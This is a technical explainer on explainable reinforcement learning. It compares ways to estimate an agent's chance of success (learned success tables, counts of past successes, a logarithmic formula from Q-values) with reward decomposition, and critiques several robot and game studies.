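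| Question | Reward per step | Reward at the end | The prediction stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the agent win the game? | 0 | 1 for a win, otherwise 0 | when the game ends |
| How many more moves will the game last? | 1 | 0 | when the game ends |
| How many steps until the halfway point of a race? | 1 | 0 | at the halfway point |

In the last example, the prediction stops while the race continues. Sutton and colleagues built a system that learns many such predictions in parallel from a robot's sensors.

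The definition doesn't require an agent that pursues a goal. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) applies it to machines that wear out. One prediction estimates how long the machine will last, and others give the probability of each type of failure. A robot's designer could similarly predict the chance that the robot will drop an object, which may be more useful than a single success probability.

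### Exploration and old data

The P-table describes the agent as it behaved while producing the data, including its exploration. Suppose a robot knows a ten-step route perfectly, but exploration during training makes it take a fatal wrong turn with probability 2% at each step. After a correct first move, nine risky steps remain, so the P-value of that move is about 0.98⁹, or 83%, even though the robot always succeeds once the designer switches exploration off.

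A designer can predict how likely the robot is to succeed when it doesn't explore by setting a′ in the update to the action with the highest Q-value in s′, instead of the action the robot actually takes next. The update shouldn't use the action with the highest P-value, because the table would then describe a robot that always picks the action most likely to succeed, which this robot may not do.

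Sutton and colleagues distinguish the behaviour policy, which produces the data, from the target policy, which the prediction is about. When the two differ, ordinary bootstrapping can become unstable with some function approximators, so they used special learning algorithms to avoid this.

Old data cause a similar problem. If an agent succeeded in 10 of its first 100 attempts and 90 of the next 100, a classifier trained on all of them will estimate its chance of success at about 50%. The P-table adapts faster because it gives recent attempts more weight, but it still lags behind an agent that is improving quickly.

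### Endless loops

In an endless loop with γ = 1, the update leaves the existing prediction unchanged, even if it is wrong. In the variant of the two-room task from the previous section, entering room B always works and gives a bonus of 0.5. An agent that heads straight for the goal succeeds with probability 0.9. Suppose its P-table contains the correct value, 0.9, for both going forward from room A and going back from room B.

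The agent then learns that it can earn more by walking back and forth forever. Each move has φ = 0 and leads to another entry of 0.9, so the update is 0.3 × (0 + 0.9 − 0.9) = 0. The table therefore still shows a 90% chance of success, even though the agent will never reach the goal.

Any other number would also remain unchanged if both entries had it, because the update only requires the two entries to be equal. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, rule out such cases by assuming that the equations for the values have only one solution. This assumption holds if there is a discount, or if every policy has some chance of ending the attempt from every state.

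Exploration can also break the loop, but slowly. With the action rule and settings of Cruz and colleagues, the looping agent would try for the goal about once in 330 visits to room B. Its chance of eventual success really is 90%, but it will usually need hundreds of moves, which a person who hears "90%" is unlikely to expect.

A deadline solves both problems, as long as the update treats running out of time as a failure and doesn't add a prediction for the state where the attempt stopped. The predictor then also needs the remaining time as an input. Another remedy is a slight discount, which gradually pulls the predictions in a loop down to 0. But even with γ = 0.99, the prediction for a certain success on the fiftieth move would be 61%.

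A program given all the possible transitions can identify the loops in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) describes a standard calculation of this kind, which starts the values at 0 wherever an agent could stay forever without completing the task. Starting the P-table at 0 is not enough for a learning agent, because the agent may have raised the entries before it began to loop.

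### Choosing what counts as success

Someone has to decide when the flag is 1, which is easy for a robot that has to reach a table but harder when a result can be partly right. Suppose one sorting arm always places five of its six objects correctly. Another places all six correctly in five attempts out of six, and none in the other. Both place five objects correctly on average.

| Definition of success | Always five objects | All six or none |
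|---|---|---|
| All six objects | 0% | 83% |
| At least five objects | 100% | 83% |
| A random draw, with the share of objects placed as the chance of success | 83% | 83% |

The random draw comes from *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026). The draw turns a graded score into a success or failure without changing which policies are best, because the chance of success equals the average score. This is useful for training, but it makes the two arms look identical, so the percentage is as ambiguous as the average it replaces.

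A threshold, such as "at least five objects", is easier to understand but can favour the wrong action. Russo illustrates this with a choice between 100 options that pay random amounts between 0 and 1. The best option usually pays close to its average of 0.9. The others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or close to 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the best option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical other option about 30%. With a threshold of 0.99, these rates fall to 1.5% and 6.4%, so the worse option is more likely to succeed.

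Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define success as a total reward above a chosen threshold. With shaping, this works if the total contains only task rewards. If it also included the bonus of 0.5 for entering room B, a robot could reach a total of 1 by entering the room twice, without reaching the goal.

Some tasks have no natural end, such as keeping a building warm or a robot upright. The designer can choose a time window and predict, for example, the chance that the robot stays upright for the next minute. This chance depends heavily on the length of the window. A robot with a 1% chance of falling in each minute has a 99% chance of staying upright for one minute, but only a 55% chance for an hour.

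### When the agent takes the worse odds

Even a perfectly accurate success probability may not explain the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can take a fast action that succeeds at once with probability 0.8, or a slow one that succeeds on the fifth step with probability 0.95. The reward is 1 for success and γ is 0.9.

| Action | Q-value | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 | 80% |
| Slow | 0.95 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.62 | 95% |

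The agent takes the fast action because discounting gives it the higher Q-value. With γ above about 0.958, the same agent would take the slow action. The explanation "I took this action because it has an 80% chance of success" states the probability correctly but doesn't give the reason for the choice. Judged by success probability alone, the choice looks like a mistake, because the slow action is more likely to succeed.

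This is a problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what caused the choice. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the two columns agree. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for starting the slow action, its Q-value rises to 0.82 and the agent takes it. The explanation "I chose the slow action because it succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 80%" then sounds convincing, but the agent chose the action because of the bonus.

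Mixing up the two columns can also mislead a designer about the training data. In success conditioning, the method studied by Russo and by Brun and Sun, an agent learns to imitate its successful attempts. The new probability of an action is its old probability times Q(s, a)/V(s). If the agent has taken both actions equally often, the success probabilities give 54% for the slow action, which is its share of the successful attempts, while the discounted Q-values give 44%. Brun and Sun prove that the method still works with discounted values under their assumptions, but the new probabilities no longer equal each action's share of the successful attempts.

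#### Is the disagreement useful?

A defender of the P-table could reply that the disagreement is informative. A designer who sees the agent choose 80% over 95% learns that the reward favours something other than success. The designer may have wanted this, for example if the robot has to catch a falling cup. Otherwise, it is a warning that the discount is too strong or a bonus is too large. An explanation that always matched the agent's choice would never give this warning.

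This seems right for people who inspect and correct agents, but they need to see the probabilities of the actions the agent rejected. A user who hears only "80%" has no reason to suspect that a better option existed. Someone who sees the disagreement still can't tell from it alone whether the cause is the discount, a shaping reward or an error in either table.

Errors are especially likely for actions that the agent rarely takes. If the agent has tried the slow action only 20 times and succeeded 19 times, the data are consistent with a true success probability from about 76% to 99%, so the slow action might be no safer than the fast one. Before changing the reward, a designer should have the agent try the rejected action more often.

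Another response is to make the agent use the predictions it gives as reasons. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) builds several general value functions into the agent's Q-values, so the predictions influence the choice. However, the agent combines them nonlinearly, which makes their contributions hard to compare.

An agent could also choose actions directly by their P-values. The explanation would then be faithful, but the agent would choose the slow action no matter how long it took, and the shaping rewards would no longer help it decide what to try.

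### An artificial success state

Abraham's *Reducing Scalar Rewards to Binary Success* (2026) showed that the value in any task with a discount and bounded rewards corresponds to a success probability. This success is an artificial event, so the result doesn't remove the need for a separate success predictor.

Abraham adds two imaginary end states to the task, one for success and one for failure. At each step, the original task continues with probability γ. Otherwise it stops, and the reward r determines the chance of ending in the success state:

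1/2 + r/(2R)

Here R is the largest size a reward can have, so the highest possible reward makes success certain and the lowest makes it impossible. If the agent reaches a real end state, it goes to the success or failure state with equal probability. The total probability of ending in the success state is then

P(success state) = 1/2 + (1 − γ)V(s)/(2R)

The probability increases linearly with the value, so the policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other. Abraham uses this to train critics as classifiers, which can work better than training them to predict the value as a number. In the experiments, these critics did about as well as ordinary ones or slightly better.

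The new probabilities are hard to relate to the task. In the original two rooms, with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, they are 53.6% for room A and 54.5% for room B. A robot certain to fail has 50%, and one certain to succeed on its next move has 55%, so reaching the goal adds at most five percentage points.

Abraham also gives a version for rewards with different upper and lower limits, and uses it in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1, the probability is (1 − γ)V(s). In the variant with a bonus of 0.5, this formula gives a probability of 13.1% for the robot that heads for the goal and 26.3% for the robot that walks back and forth forever, although the second robot never completes the task.

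Both percentages are correct, because the success state represents high reward, whatever the designer chooses to reward. Abraham describes this state as an unobserved addition to the original task. People can check a P-value of 81% by counting how often the robot reaches its goal, but they can't watch a robot reach the success state. To check the 26.3%, they would have to simulate the random stops and draws using the shaped reward.

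## Experiments with simulated robots: three ways to estimate success

In experiments on simulated robots in 2020, Cruz and colleagues compared the P-table with two other ways to estimate success. A journal published their paper the following year. Only the P-table requires learning a second set of predictions. The memory-based method counts how often past attempts succeeded, and the introspection-based method converts the Q-value into a percentage with a logarithmic formula. The formula came closest to the counts in the experiments, but it mostly measures how far away the reward is, and it fails badly once a designer shapes the reward.

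### Counting past successes

*Memory based explainable reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2019) introduced the memory-based method. The agent records the states it passes through and the actions it takes, then updates two counts for each state-action pair. Tₜ is the number of times it has taken that action in that state, and Tₛ is the number of those times that were part of a successful attempt. The estimated success probability is Tₛ/Tₜ.

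The slides of a talk by Cruz (2023), *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, give the results for one square of a 3 × 4 grid:

| Action | Q-value | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Down | −0.181 | 73.6% |
| Right | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| Up | −0.998 | 0% |
| Left | −0.998 | 0% |

The island example in the introduction is based on these numbers, which suggest that the 0.181 printed in the later study is missing a minus sign.

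The method counts every move separately, even when several belong to the same attempt. Suppose a robot waits once in a room and then reaches its goal, but on a second attempt waits there four times and then fails. Half of the attempts succeeded, but the method estimates the chance of success after waiting as 1/5, or 20%. With a fixed policy, this imbalance disappears as the number of attempts grows.

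But a learning agent's policy changes. Like the classifier trained on old data in the previous section, the counts still reflect old behavior, so the estimate is an average over all the policies the agent has had since training began.

Cruz and colleagues also objected that the memory grows with every attempt, which led them to look for alternatives. But their pseudocode empties the list at the start of each attempt, so a small task needs only the two counts for each pair and a record of the current attempt. Camera images are harder, because the robot may never see exactly the same image twice, which would leave nothing to count. The method still works where states recur, and *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2022) applied it to an agent that splits its task into subtasks.

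### From a Q-value to a percentage

The introspection-based method uses only the Q-value, which the agent has anyway. Its derivation starts from a task where the only reward is R, for success, and the agent is certain to get it after n steps of delay. The Q-value is then

Q = R × γⁿ

and anyone who knows R and γ can work out the delay:

n = log_γ(Q/R)

The formula is correct for the case it describes, but so far it has given a step count, and its derivation assumes that success is certain.

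Cruz and colleagues then turn the number of steps into a probability:

P̂ = (1 − σ) × (n/(2 × log_γ 10) + 1)

which is the same as

P̂ = (1 − σ) × (½ × log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

Here σ is the chance that a move doesn't go as intended, and the designer has to supply it. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

This second step is curve-fitting, since nothing about the task implies a logarithm to base 10, a factor of ½ or the added 1. The researchers say they chose these constants to make the curve resemble those of the other two methods and the values look plausible as probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 0, the estimate drops by 2.3 percentage points for every step of delay.

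### The six-room experiment

In the main test, a simulated robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. Two symmetrical routes lead there. Each of the four rooms along the way has an exit, and the robot fails if it takes one. In every room the robot can go left, go right or stay. The rewards are the 1 and −1 described in the previous section.

Cruz and colleagues trained 20 agents for 300 attempts each, with γ = 0.9. In one version, every move worked as intended (σ = 0). In the other, with σ = 0.1, a move sometimes took the robot to a different neighbouring room or left it where it was. They then measured how far the P-table and the formula were from the memory-based count for each of the three possible first moves. As a control, they also used the count with 20% random noise added.

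| Estimate | Mean squared error, σ = 0 | Mean squared error, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P-table | 0.0110–0.0178 | 0.0153–0.0171 |
| Formula | 0.0065–0.0095 | 0.0045–0.0068 |
| Count with added noise | 0.0187–0.0245 | 0.0166–0.0271 |

Taking the square root of these numbers gives a typical error of about 10 to 13 percentage points for the P-table and 7 to 10 for the formula. For one of the moves with σ = 0.1, the P-table was slightly further from the count than the noisy control (0.0171 against 0.0166). The formula did better than the control in every case and needs no extra memory, so the researchers considered it a good substitute for counting.

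All these errors are measured against the count, which lags behind a learning agent because it still includes early failures. A method that tracked the agent's current chance of success perfectly would therefore have scored badly, which may be part of why the P-table did worse. In the version with σ = 0.1, the P-table's estimates ended up slightly above the counts. The researchers attribute this to its discount factor of 1, but the counts aren't discounted either, so the early failures seem a better explanation.

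The experiment's settings support the same conclusion. With σ = 0, a robot that has learned the route and tried an exit once would take that exit again less than 1% of the time under the published rule for choosing actions. A trained robot should therefore reach the table in well over 90% of its attempts, yet all three methods ended with estimates of around 90%. The count was probably that low because it included the early failures, while the formula gave 89% (½ × log₁₀(0.6) + 1) because the Q-values had settled a little above 0.6. Even if a robot always walked straight to the table, its Q-value would be 0.81 and the formula would give only 95%.

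The agreement is also less impressive because the researchers had made the formula resemble the other two methods. They also report high correlations among all three, but any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. A more demanding test would have been to stop training, let each robot make a few hundred attempts from each room, and compare the estimates with the share that succeeded.

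### What the formula measures

A few simple cases with R = 1 and σ = 0 show how the formula behaves when the true chance of success is known:

| Case | γ | Q-value | True chance | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success after 20 steps of delay | 0.9 | 0.122 | 100% | 54% |
| Certain success after 20 steps of delay | 0.99 | 0.818 | 100% | 96% |
| Certain success after 44 steps of delay | 0.9 | 0.0097 | 100% | 0% |
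| Even chance on the next move | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% | 85% |
| One chance in ten on the next move | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| Even chance after 15 steps of delay | 0.9 | 0.103 | 50% | 51% |

The formula underestimates the probability of distant successes and overestimates the probability of risky ones. In the last row, the two errors happen to cancel. Changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the estimate for the same certain success from 54% to 96%.

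The factor 1 − σ is meant to account for risk, and it helps over short distances. In the original two-room task, where the true chances of success are 81% in room A and 90% in room B, the formula gives 93% and 98% with σ = 0, and 84% and 88% with σ = 0.1. But the formula applies the factor only once, however many risky steps remain. With ten such rooms in a row, the robot would succeed 35% of the time, but the formula would give 51%. A designer also has to know σ in advance, and σ has to be the same everywhere.

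Shaping makes the estimates much worse. With the distance potential, the values in the two rooms are 2.729 and 1.9. The formula turns these into 122% and 114%, which are both capped at 100%. A robot that is certain to fail in room A has a shaped value of 2, so it also gets 100%. The robot that walks back and forth forever to collect a bonus of 0.5 has a value of 2.63, so it gets 100% too, even though it has no chance of reaching the goal.

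R is meant to be the reward for completing the task, so one could argue for using the shaped reward for reaching the goal, which is 2, instead of 1. Room A and the robot that is certain to fail there would still get 100%, and room B would get 99%. If the potential equals the value of the best policy, the shaped values are 0 or negative, so the logarithm is undefined.

A reader who knows the potential function can add it back before applying the formula, which then gives the same results as it would without shaping. The formula's other errors remain.

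The formula has one advantage over the P-table: it always increases with Q, so it ranks the actions as the agent does unless the estimates hit a limit. This makes its explanations look more faithful, but it also makes them less accurate. In the earlier example, where a fast action succeeds 80% of the time and a slow one 95%, the agent prefers the fast action because of the discount. The formula gives 95% for the fast action and 90% for the slow one. Someone reading these estimates would think the agent had picked the safer action, and wouldn't learn that the discount was the reason for its choice.

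### The sorting arm

For the sorting arm from the introduction, whose only input was a camera image, Cruz and colleagues used only the formula. The formula's derivation assumes a single reward at the end, but the arm also earned rewards for the first five objects, so the derivation doesn't apply.

After 300 training attempts, the Q-value for grabbing an object at the start was about 0.45, averaged over ten agents. The suggested explanation was that grabbing had a 59% chance of leading to all six objects being sorted, compared with 38% for moving left. The 59% matches R = 3, the total reward for a perfect attempt. With R = 1, the reward for the last object alone, the same Q-value would give 83%. The paper doesn't compare the 59% with how often the arms sorted all six objects, so it may be far too high or far too low.

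There are reasons to doubt it. The researchers took their Q-values from the neural network's final softmax layer, which forces the values for the four actions to be positive and add up to 1. An untrained network that gives each action 0.25 would already produce a success estimate of 46%, and no action could get more than 76%. Ordinary Q-values wouldn't have solved the problem either, because an arm that places an object correctly on every third move has a discounted value of about 1.12 at the start, which the formula turns into 79%.

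The gap between 59% and 38% is also hard to believe. An arm that moves left before picking anything up wastes a move, but it can go back and carry on. At γ = 0.9, two extra steps of delay would lower the estimate by less than 5 points, and they should hardly affect the real chance of success. The softmax layer may have caused the larger gap, because it can raise the output for one action only by lowering the others.

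Some of the printed percentages don't match the formula. For the arm's Q-values of 0.161, 0.237 and 0.465 in the table in the introduction, the formula with R = 3 gives 36.5%, 44.9% and 59.5%. Cruz and colleagues used 38.4%, 55.1% and 60.8% in their study with human raters. The 55.1% is 100% minus the correct 44.9%, which suggests a mistake. In the six rooms, the formula gives 93.6% for a Q-value of 0.744, but the printed figure is 95.8%.

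### Tasks with more rewards and no clear end

Three follow-up studies applied the formula to tasks with frequent rewards. Each had to change the formula, which moved the result further from a success probability.

#### Space Invaders

In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) trained nine agents on the Atari game Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of alien ships. The game has no single reward that marks success, so they replaced R with the largest reward available in one step. An ordinary ship is worth 5 to 30 points, depending on its row, and a bonus ship that appears at random is worth 200.

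At the end of training, the Q-values at the start of the game were between 6.85 and 7.15 for all six actions, and the reported probabilities were between 67.8% and 68.8%. These Q-values give almost exactly those probabilities if R = 30. But by the researchers' own definition, R should have been 200 because of the bonus ship, which would have given probabilities of about 27%. Rainbow, the learning algorithm they used, also normally limits every reward to 1 during training. If they kept that setting, the consistent choice would have been R = 1, and every action would have had a probability of 100%.

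It isn't clear what the 68% refers to. If success means destroying the swarm of ships, 68% is probably too low, since Ayala and colleagues say all nine agents did so. They don't give a success rate to compare it with. They point out that the probabilities were too close together to explain why an agent chose one action over another, and suggest that any first move could lead to success. That is plausible, and a good success predictor might also have given probabilities this close together.

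#### Car racing

Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, tried both the formula and a learned predictor in a car-racing game. The car earns points for covering the track and loses some over time. They multiplied the reward by 1.5 whenever the car accelerated without braking, a form of shaping that is not potential-based.

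They first trained a second network on the success flag with γ = 1, as in the P-table, but its estimate stayed at 0.6 throughout training. They don't explain why. The cause may be the endless-loop problem from the previous section, where an undiscounted update leaves any constant prediction unchanged. Frames in which nothing is decided could also have had this effect, particularly if the car rarely finished a lap.

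Their solution was to train the second network on the same discounted, shaped reward as the critic, instead of the success flag, with a last layer that keeps its output between 0 and 1. This makes the network another critic, with an output that stays in the range of a probability even when the rewards it is trained to predict fall outside it.

Clipping at 100% was hiding many of the results, so they also changed the formula to rescale the estimates instead, making the lowest 0% and the highest 100%. An estimate of 62% is then only a value's position between those two extremes.

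At the end of training, the second network's estimates averaged 75% and the rescaled formula's averaged 62%. Portugal and colleagues interpret both as the agent's chance of completing the track. The two figures can't both be right, and the paper doesn't report how often the car finished. Over 200 attempts, the formula used 48.5 GB of memory and the second network 51.7 GB, with similar processor use. The formula saved only about 6% because stored images took up most of the memory.

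#### A drone looking for a mailbox

*Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) uses the most explicit shaping of these studies. A simulated drone searches for a mailbox in a square 40 metres wide, moving one metre at a time. It receives a reward of 100 for finding the mailbox, 1 for each move that brings it closer and −1 for each move away, with a further 0.1 subtracted at every step. It receives −100 if it runs out of time after 150 steps or tries to leave the square.

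Some Q-values were negative, so the formula couldn't use them. The researchers therefore rescaled the Q-values separately for each state:

Q_norm = (Q − Q_min) × (R − b)/(Q_max − Q_min)

Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest Q-values observed for any action in that state, and b is a small constant. The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes almost R.

When Q_norm then goes into the formula, it is divided by R, and R practically cancels out. The result depends only on how far Q lies between the lowest and highest values seen in that state:

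| Position between lowest and highest | Formula |
|---|---|
| 10% of the way | 50% |
| Halfway | 85% |
| 90% of the way | 98% |
| Highest | about 100% |

One could explain the drone's move left from a spot near one corner by saying that it had a 97% chance of success, compared with 88% for moving right. These percentages correspond to Q-values 87% and 58% of the way up the range. The researchers had expected this ranking because a randomly placed mailbox is more likely to be on the side away from the corner. However, the Q-values were already in that order, and rescaling can't change it.

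Schroeter and colleagues attribute the high percentages to an easy task in which a bad move doesn't end the attempt. That may have contributed, but every Q-value in the upper half of the range gets at least 85%, however hard the task is. They acknowledge the main flaw, which is that if the agent hasn't learned the task properly, its highest Q-values may still produce high success probabilities. Suppose a drone with no chance of succeeding has Q-values between −100 and −90 in some state. An action with a Q-value of −91 is 90% of the way up that range, so it gets a 98% probability of success.

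They also tried an endless version, where a new mailbox appears each time the drone finds one. Moving closer still earned 1, but moving away no longer carried a penalty, so a drone could earn the bonus on every second move by flying back and forth, although flying straight to the mailbox earned more. The formula again gave values of 86 to 97% for their example moves, but the paper doesn't define what counts as success in a search that never ends.

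### Keeping time and probability apart

The formula, which mixes the time until success with the chance of success, is now mainly of historical interest. Recent work on robots offers better ways to deal with both quantities.

Some systems, such as the one in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, present the time as a time, so readers needn't mistake a low value for a low probability.

Other methods learn the probability of success directly from outcomes. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* uses an update much like the one for the P-table, with a large vision-language model in place of the table. Bootstrapping without a discount therefore does not always produce the stuck estimate seen in the car-racing study. The paper compares its model with Robometer, which estimates how far a task has progressed. In one failed attempt, a robot lifted a bowl and then tipped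 it over. The success model's estimate rose with the lift and fell when the placement went wrong, while Robometer's score stayed high. On one set of simulated tasks, the success model's mean squared error in predicting the outcome was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for a version of Robometer trained further on those tasks. On a second set, the errors were 0.04 and 0.13.

The success model is easy to read, but the paper uses its estimate p to train the robot, with p − 1 as the reward for each step. A critic trained on this reward no longer predicts success. For example, without a discount, the value of twenty more steps with p steady at 0.8 is −4.

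A critic can also predict time and probability together. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ACRO*, trained one to predict a completion rate λ, which is the rate at which a robot that hasn't finished yet will finish at each future moment. The chance of success within a time h is then

1 − exp(−∫₀ʰ λ(u) du)

With a constant rate of 0.05 per step, the robot has a 63% chance of finishing within 20 steps and a 95% chance of finishing within 60. If the rate drops to 0 after 20 steps, the chance stays at 63% after that, and the remaining 37% is the chance of never finishing. When the robot is certain to succeed in 20 steps, the logarithmic formula gives 54%, but the estimate should be close to 0% for finishing within 10 steps and close to 100% for finishing within 30. Training can also use attempts that someone cut short, because they show that the robot hadn't finished by then.

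Lee and colleagues use the critic to decide when a robot should stop, go back along its path and try again. With the same robot policy and the same limit on movement, this raised successes on a real robot from 26 to 39 out of 60. The result shows that the critic's predictions help in choosing when to retry, but a critic can do this even if its percentages are systematically too high or too low.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) also tested whether an estimate contains anything beyond distance, using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers trained simple predictors of success on the models' internal activations. They then compared moments from the same task and time step, so that neither the task nor the elapsed time could reveal the outcome. The predictors could still tell successes from failures. When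 the researchers used a predictor to choose between possible movements, the success rate at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, but a task with a drawer hardly improved.

A similar comparison would have been easy in the six rooms. With σ = 0.1, the researchers could have made one exit harder to avoid, so that two rooms were equally far from the table but differed in risk. They could then have checked each method's estimates against the share of successful attempts, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues do for robot policies, to see how much of the difference the estimates reflected.

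## Experiments that split the value into readable parts

A success predictor estimates how likely the agent is to succeed, but doesn't show what drove its choice. Reward decomposition addresses this by splitting the Q-value. If the reward is a sum of terms, the agent can learn a separate Q-value for each term and choose actions by their sum.

In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.2 makes the agent choose the slow action, which succeeds 95% of the time, over the fast one, which succeeds 80% of the time. Two critics, one for the task reward and one for the bonus, show why:

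| Action | Task part | Shaping part | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Fast | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Slow minus fast | −0.18 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

The task reward alone favours the fast action, so the bonus decided the choice, which the success probabilities alone would not show.

With potential-based shaping, the correct shaping part is −Φ(s) for every action in a state s, so it doesn't affect how the actions rank. If a critic gives different shaping parts for two actions in the same state, at least one of them is wrong.

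### Why the parts have to share a policy

The parts add up to the Q-value as long as each one predicts its own rewards under the same policy:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

An earlier method gave this up in order to learn faster. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), the basic version updates each part c with whichever next action is best for that part alone:

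Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

This can go wrong even in the two-room variant where the robot can walk back and forth to collect a bonus for entering room B. With a bonus of 0.1, the best policy is still to head for the goal. The parts in room B are:

| | Go for the goal | Go back |
|---|---|---|
| Task part, shared policy | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Shaping part, shared policy | 0 | 0.09 |
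| **Sum** | **0.90** | **0.82** |
| Task part, own best actions | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Shaping part, own best actions | 0 | 0.47 |
| **Sum** | **0.90** | **1.20** |

In the lower half of the table, the task part for going back is the value of then returning and finishing, while the shaping part is the value of walking back and forth forever. The robot can't do both, but the sum includes both values, so going back scores higher than finishing. A robot that always chooses the action with the highest sum never reaches the goal.

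Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, avoid this with a method called drQ. In the new state s′, the agent first adds up the parts and finds the action a⁺ with the highest total. It then uses that one action to update every part:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

They proved that, when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, each part converges to its correct value under the best policy. The standard proof covers only the total, because it requires updates that steadily shrink the error. Updates to the parts may not do this early in training, but the researchers showed that they do after a finite number of steps.

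A related method, drSARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even when that action is random exploration. Its parts also add up correctly, but like the P-table, they describe the agent as it behaves while exploring.

Splitting a value correctly into parts can show a change that is hard to see in the total. When the bonus in the two rooms rises from 0.18 to 0.20, the robot starts to loop forever. Room B's value rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but its source changes from entirely task reward to entirely bonuses.

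### What the parts revealed

Juozapaitis and colleagues first tested the methods in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the correct parts exactly. Neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA learned the best route, and their parts were almost exactly correct. The hybrid architecture learned neither the best route nor accurate parts. In the cell directly below the treasure, its agent kept walking into a wall until the attempt ended. The parts showed the same double counting as in the two rooms. For every move except the one that took the treasure and ended the attempt, the agent predicted both the treasure and some gold.

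In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must land gently on a pad. It earns 100 for landing and −100 for crashing, loses points for using fuel, and gets shaping rewards for its angle, speed, leg contact and distance from the pad. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract each part of the second action's value from the same part of the first's. They then look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose firing the main engine is better than doing nothing by 6 for speed, 4 for distance and 1 for crashing, but worse by 3 for fuel and 2 for angle. The disadvantages add up to 5, so the advantage in speed is enough to explain the choice.

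The researchers found that shaping rewards accounted for almost all of the agent's choices. Even close to the pad, where they had expected the risk of crashing to matter most, the agent fired its engine because of the shaping terms for speed and distance.

The reason those terms mattered so much is less clear. In the standard Lunar Lander code, each shaping reward is the change in a score since the last step. This is close to the potential-based form, but it leaves out the discount and doesn't set the score to 0 at the end. If both were corrected, the correct shaping parts would be the same for every action. The differences between actions must therefore come from these two omissions or from errors in the network, and the chart of parts can't show which.

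In the hybrid architecture, the value estimates for some pure penalties, such as the speed penalty, were large positive numbers when they should never be positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, which produced small positive values early on that later updates amplified. Such an error is easy to spot in a part whose sign is known but very hard to spot in the total.

#### Large parts that don't matter

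A part of the value estimate can be large without affecting the agent's choice, if the agent will collect about the same amount of that reward whatever it does. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues therefore measure a part's influence, which is how much removing that part would alter the preferred direction of change in the action.

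In Lunar Lander, the shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, which the researchers describe as possible overreliance on shaping. A two-legged robot on rough ground tended to stand still early in training because the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward. When the researchers gradually raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1, the robot made more progress early in training.

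They also compared the parts with the rewards that the agent went on to collect. After touchdown, the landing part stayed flat even though the reward was getting closer. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's inputs don't change during that delay. Adding an input for the time since the lander stopped moving made the prediction much better. The cause would have been much harder to find from the total value alone.

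Learning more values can make training harder. A simple version of the method did clearly worse than the same algorithm with a single value. After two changes to the training procedure, it did slightly better on average across eight tasks.

### Separate critics for task, bonus and shaping

Some agents have separate values for reasons unrelated to explanation. Random network distillation, from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), is a well-known case. A fixed network with random parameters turns each game image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The second network's errors are larger for unfamiliar images, so the agent receives the error as a bonus for exploring.

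The critic has two outputs, or heads. One predicts the game's own rewards, the other predicts the bonuses, and their sum is the value. This lets the game-reward prediction stop when the game ends while the bonus prediction continues into the next game. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards. But when both predictions stopped at the end of the game, a critic with two heads did no better than a critic with one.

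Splitting the value still helps a reader interpret it. The bonuses shrink as the images become familiar, so the total can fall while the agent is getting better at the game. The task head doesn't have this problem, although it still predicts the score of an agent that deliberately explores.

Random network distillation is now mainly a baseline. *TABX* (2026), a simulator of battles between teams of agents, uses it with separate estimates for task reward and bonus. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that trains two policies. The first maximizes task reward. The second collects all the data and seeks both task reward and unfamiliar situations. The task critic predicts the first policy's rewards, and the novelty critic predicts how much novelty the second policy can reach.

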